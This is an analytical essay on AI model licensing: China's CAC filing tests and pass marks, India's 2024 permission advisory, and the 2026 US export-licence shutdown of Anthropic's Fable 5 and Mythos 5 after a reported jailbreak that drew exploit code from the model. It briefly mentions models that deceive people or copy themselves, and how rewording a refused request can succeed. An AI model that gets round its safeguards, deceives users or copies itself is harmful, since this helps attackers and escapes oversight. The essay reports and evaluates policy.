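| Answers to questions about all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training material, read by people | None set | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

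The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture. Without them, a developer could pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

Pass marks like these are easy to check, but the provider writes the questions, so it can train the model on them. This is presumably one reason officials also ask their own questions.

The pass marks are also much too low for the most dangerous requests. A model can pass while answering 5% of the questions it should refuse. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tried 14 wordings of a request would have a 51% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴). That may be tolerable for an insulting joke, but not for instructions on making a virus. The 2024 document tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical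 weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

A national standard with broadly the same tests, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so companies can in theory ignore it, but few will if the officials who decide on their filings use it as a guide.

### Who decides, and how often the answer is no

The CAC doesn't depend on AI companies for money, and no company can choose a friendlier examiner. But it is the office of a Communist Party commission, so it isn't independent of the country's political leaders. It judges a model partly by the opinions in the model's output, which is the abuse that American courts try to prevent when a government licenses speech.

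Outsiders cannot tell how often the CAC refuses applications, because it publishes a list of services that have completed the filing but no list of rejected or withdrawn applications. It also leaves some applications waiting. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC had delayed AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for iPhones in China, as trade tensions with the United States grew. A delay like this can have the same effect as a refusal, but the applicant receives no reasons and has no decision to appeal.

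By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. By then, another 306 apps and features had completed a lighter registration with local officials for products that use a model someone else has already filed. The system hasn't stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier, which is some evidence against the claim that any prior approval would end innovation. This is weaker evidence about a strict safety licence, because the Chinese tests mostly cover content and a company can do its research without approval.

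### Duties after the filing

A provider has continuing duties once its service is open. It must handle complaints and protect children from overuse. If it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter. It must also repeat the security assessment after an important update. Officials can inspect the service and ask where the training data came from.

If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures let officials issue a warning and order the provider to correct the fault. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service. In 2024 officials in Chongqing made an AI writing website stop generating text for 15 days. The algorithm rules also let the authority cancel a filing that a company obtained by deception. In June 2025 the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the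 first stage of a campaign against misuse. The campaign's targets included unfiled services.

Recent changes have mostly added duties rather than approvals. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 mention AI for the first time and call for stronger monitoring of its risks, but they don't turn the filing into a formal licence. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for companion chatbots that would require a new security assessment once a provider had a million registered users.

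The Interim Measures make providers responsible for content as if they had produced it themselves, but don't require insurance or a compensation fund. The Measures regulate services, so they don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download. A company can use a powerful model internally without a filing.

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's IT ministry told online platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The week before, a minister had said that an answer from Google's Gemini about the prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke Indian law.

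The ministry had called for permission before it had any procedure for giving it. The advisory didn't say which office would decide, what a company had to show or how long a decision would take, so a company that wanted to obey could not have known how to apply. The advisory also didn't define "under-tested". Start-ups protested, and a minister said within days that the rule was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but still asked platforms to label unreliable models.

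### An order that disclaimed licensing

The American government at first promised not to require permission to release AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to create the classified hacking benchmark and design a voluntary framework for examining models before release. According to the Federal Register, nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

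This disclaimer applied only to the section on frontier models. The order's general provisions preserved every power that other laws had given federal agencies. They also created no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that had relied on the disclaimer could not have sued the government for breaking it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find a model's risks. The government found a way to deal with an uncooperative developer before the framework was finished.

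### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws.

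On Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

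The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reported a worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

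Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government hasn't published an assessment to compare with it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration said the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

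### A licence requirement sent by private letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The department doesn't publish them. Before June 2026, it had never used one to bar every foreign national from a commercial product that had previously needed no licence.

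The letter imposing the licence requirement on Anthropic received less scrutiny than an application for a licence under it normally would. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences.

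A representative asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, using assessments from CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. A sound evaluation would be a good reason to act, but he didn't describe its results.

American agencies normally have to warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply before withdrawing its licence. Anthropic also had no right to this, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from that procedure and from the usual kind of court review. Congress had good reasons for these exemptions, since a public hearing could help a smuggler or reveal secrets, but they are harder to defend when the decision switches off a product with hundreds of millions of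 users.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for an explanation. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the government had first requested a voluntary pause, whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually find the last two answers in the law.

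### Is access to a model an export?

The government's legal case depended on whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as "exporting" it. Anthropic sending the weights to Paris would look like an export. But a customer in Paris who types a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the same computers.

American export law also covers some transfers that never leave the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving an ordinary user access to Fable 5 isn't such a release. The user never sees the weights, the design or the source code, and under a 2016 rule from the department, the mere possibility of access to technology isn't a release.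 Anthropic's own foreign engineers are a harder case, because some of them work directly with the weights.

The department's earlier position differed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), its official opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department didn't already have it.

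The government's best argument is probably that a foreign company might acquire much of what a model's weights contain through distillation, which means training a rival on the model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from compiled software. Engineers can sometimes recover the code, yet the rules don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

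Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also suggested that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the dispute over release, because the user receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still thought the legal authority plausible, although the facts were unclear.

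The letter's breadth is difficult to defend even if access counts as an export. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer. The other provision fits better because it allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but the representatives asked whether the department had followed the provision's consultation procedure.

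A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the United States in federal court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and said the shutdown threatened its existence. Anthropic took no part in the case.

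Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from the company's lawyers. No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so the Commerce Department could send a similar letter and restart the dispute.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. More than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, regained access to the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he didn't publish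 the terms.

On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" to export either one. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the model had to be offline for 18 days, though CAISI may have had concerns that Anthropic didn't mention.

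The company also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. In a licence, these promises would be conditions that other people could read and challenge. Lutnick's letters exempted Anthropic from the licence requirement instead of granting it a licence, so there was no public document in which to include the promises.

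To partly make up for the lack of a standard, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use such a scale to decide in advance which jailbreaks justify a repair within a week and which justify a shutdown. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored low on how much new ability it gives an attacker.

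### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The company had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and had planned to release it to everyone. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

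OpenAI received no public order and did not give up a licence. The request came two weeks after another developer had lost its main products in an evening, though any company might have agreed to such a request if it thought its model could help hackers. Kessler later made the connection fairly explicit when a representative asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

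### An emergency measure, or licensing without law?

The case for the government is that a model with unusual hacking skills had apparently lost part of its protection, and no AI statute gave officials a way to respond. Export controls were available and worked within hours. A slower procedure would have left the model open to attackers in the meantime. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most customers did not yet depend on it. The Commerce Department's spokesman pointed out that the government had resolved its concerns in just two weeks. The company also strengthened its safeguards.

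The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the system that followed, in which the president's officials decide in secret what a model must achieve, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It gives the example of a government that lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. It also points to the administration's other quarrel with Anthropic, in which the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

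The libertarian Cato Institute opposes even a formal licensing system, because it thinks a drug-style regulator for AI would invite political favouritism and protect large companies. Yet it calls the June events a "licensing system in disguise" and considers them worse than formal licensing, because a regulator like the FDA at least has to act on technical grounds, give reasons and allow an appeal. Both organisations want Congress to write rules that limit the president's power.

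The evidence partly supports both readings. Emergency powers exist for cases like this, where a credible warning leads officials to stop a new model for a few days, and no published evidence proves that the officials acted in bad faith. But an emergency measure should have an end date and a test for lifting it, and Anthropic was given neither. The preview of GPT-5.6 is stronger evidence of licensing than the shutdown, because a developer waited for official approval before a general release even though no law required it to.

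Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the underlying problem is a shortage of moderate measures. The United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a model's security risks, and no remedies proportionate to the risks it finds. An authority that could amend a proper licence could have ordered Anthropic to block one kind of request, or to check the identity of anyone doing security work, while leaving the rest of the service running.

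### What the voluntary framework became

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration didn't publish the final text, so the public knows its contents only from people who attended briefings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a US framework for reviewing closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those abilities or risks. The review lasts 30 days and involves officials from several parts of the administration, so no single office is responsible for the result. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves little time to correct a serious fault.

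During those 30 days, the developer is supposed to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. This is stricter than many bills in Congress, which leave a company free to use an unreleased model internally.

The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download, and states that it doesn't restrict them after release. If the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, these models need more scrutiny than closed ones. The exclusion does protect researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and it reflects the US government's limited control over the many strong open models from China. China's filing system has a similar gap because it regulates public services rather than the publication of weights. So neither country has a clear system for deciding whether a developer may publish the weights of a dangerous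 model.

Pressure to release the text has had little effect. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit related to the undisclosed framework, and that the group Protect Democracy was among the framework's critics. The framework was still secret a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and when Conner wrote about it in mid-October.

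No published rule has replaced it, and the September accord that Mascellino described doesn't require approval for releases. Review therefore remains voluntary, though developers have strong reasons to accept it, and the government could use export controls against any that refuse.

| Feature | China's filing | US export order, June 2026 | US voluntary framework, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
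| Burden of proof on the applicant | Present. The provider submits tests and waits for clearance. | Partial. Anthropic had to satisfy officials, who had set no public test. | Absent on paper. A developer may decline the review. |
| Independent refusal | Partial. The CAC can refuse, but answers to the Communist Party and publishes no refusals. | Partial. The Commerce Secretary could refuse, but answers to the president. | Partial. The review is voluntary, but officials could still turn to export controls. |
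| Conditions | Present. Providers must label output, handle complaints and repeat assessments. | Partial. Lutnick limited who could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic made promises outside any licence. | Partial. The reported rules on security and staff access apply during the review. |
| Revocation | Present. Officials can suspend a service, and cancel a filing obtained by deception. | Present. Lutnick could remove an approved organisation at any time. | Partial. Officials would have to use another law. |
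| Advance liability | Absent. The rules require no insurance or fund. | Absent. | Absent from the reported terms. |
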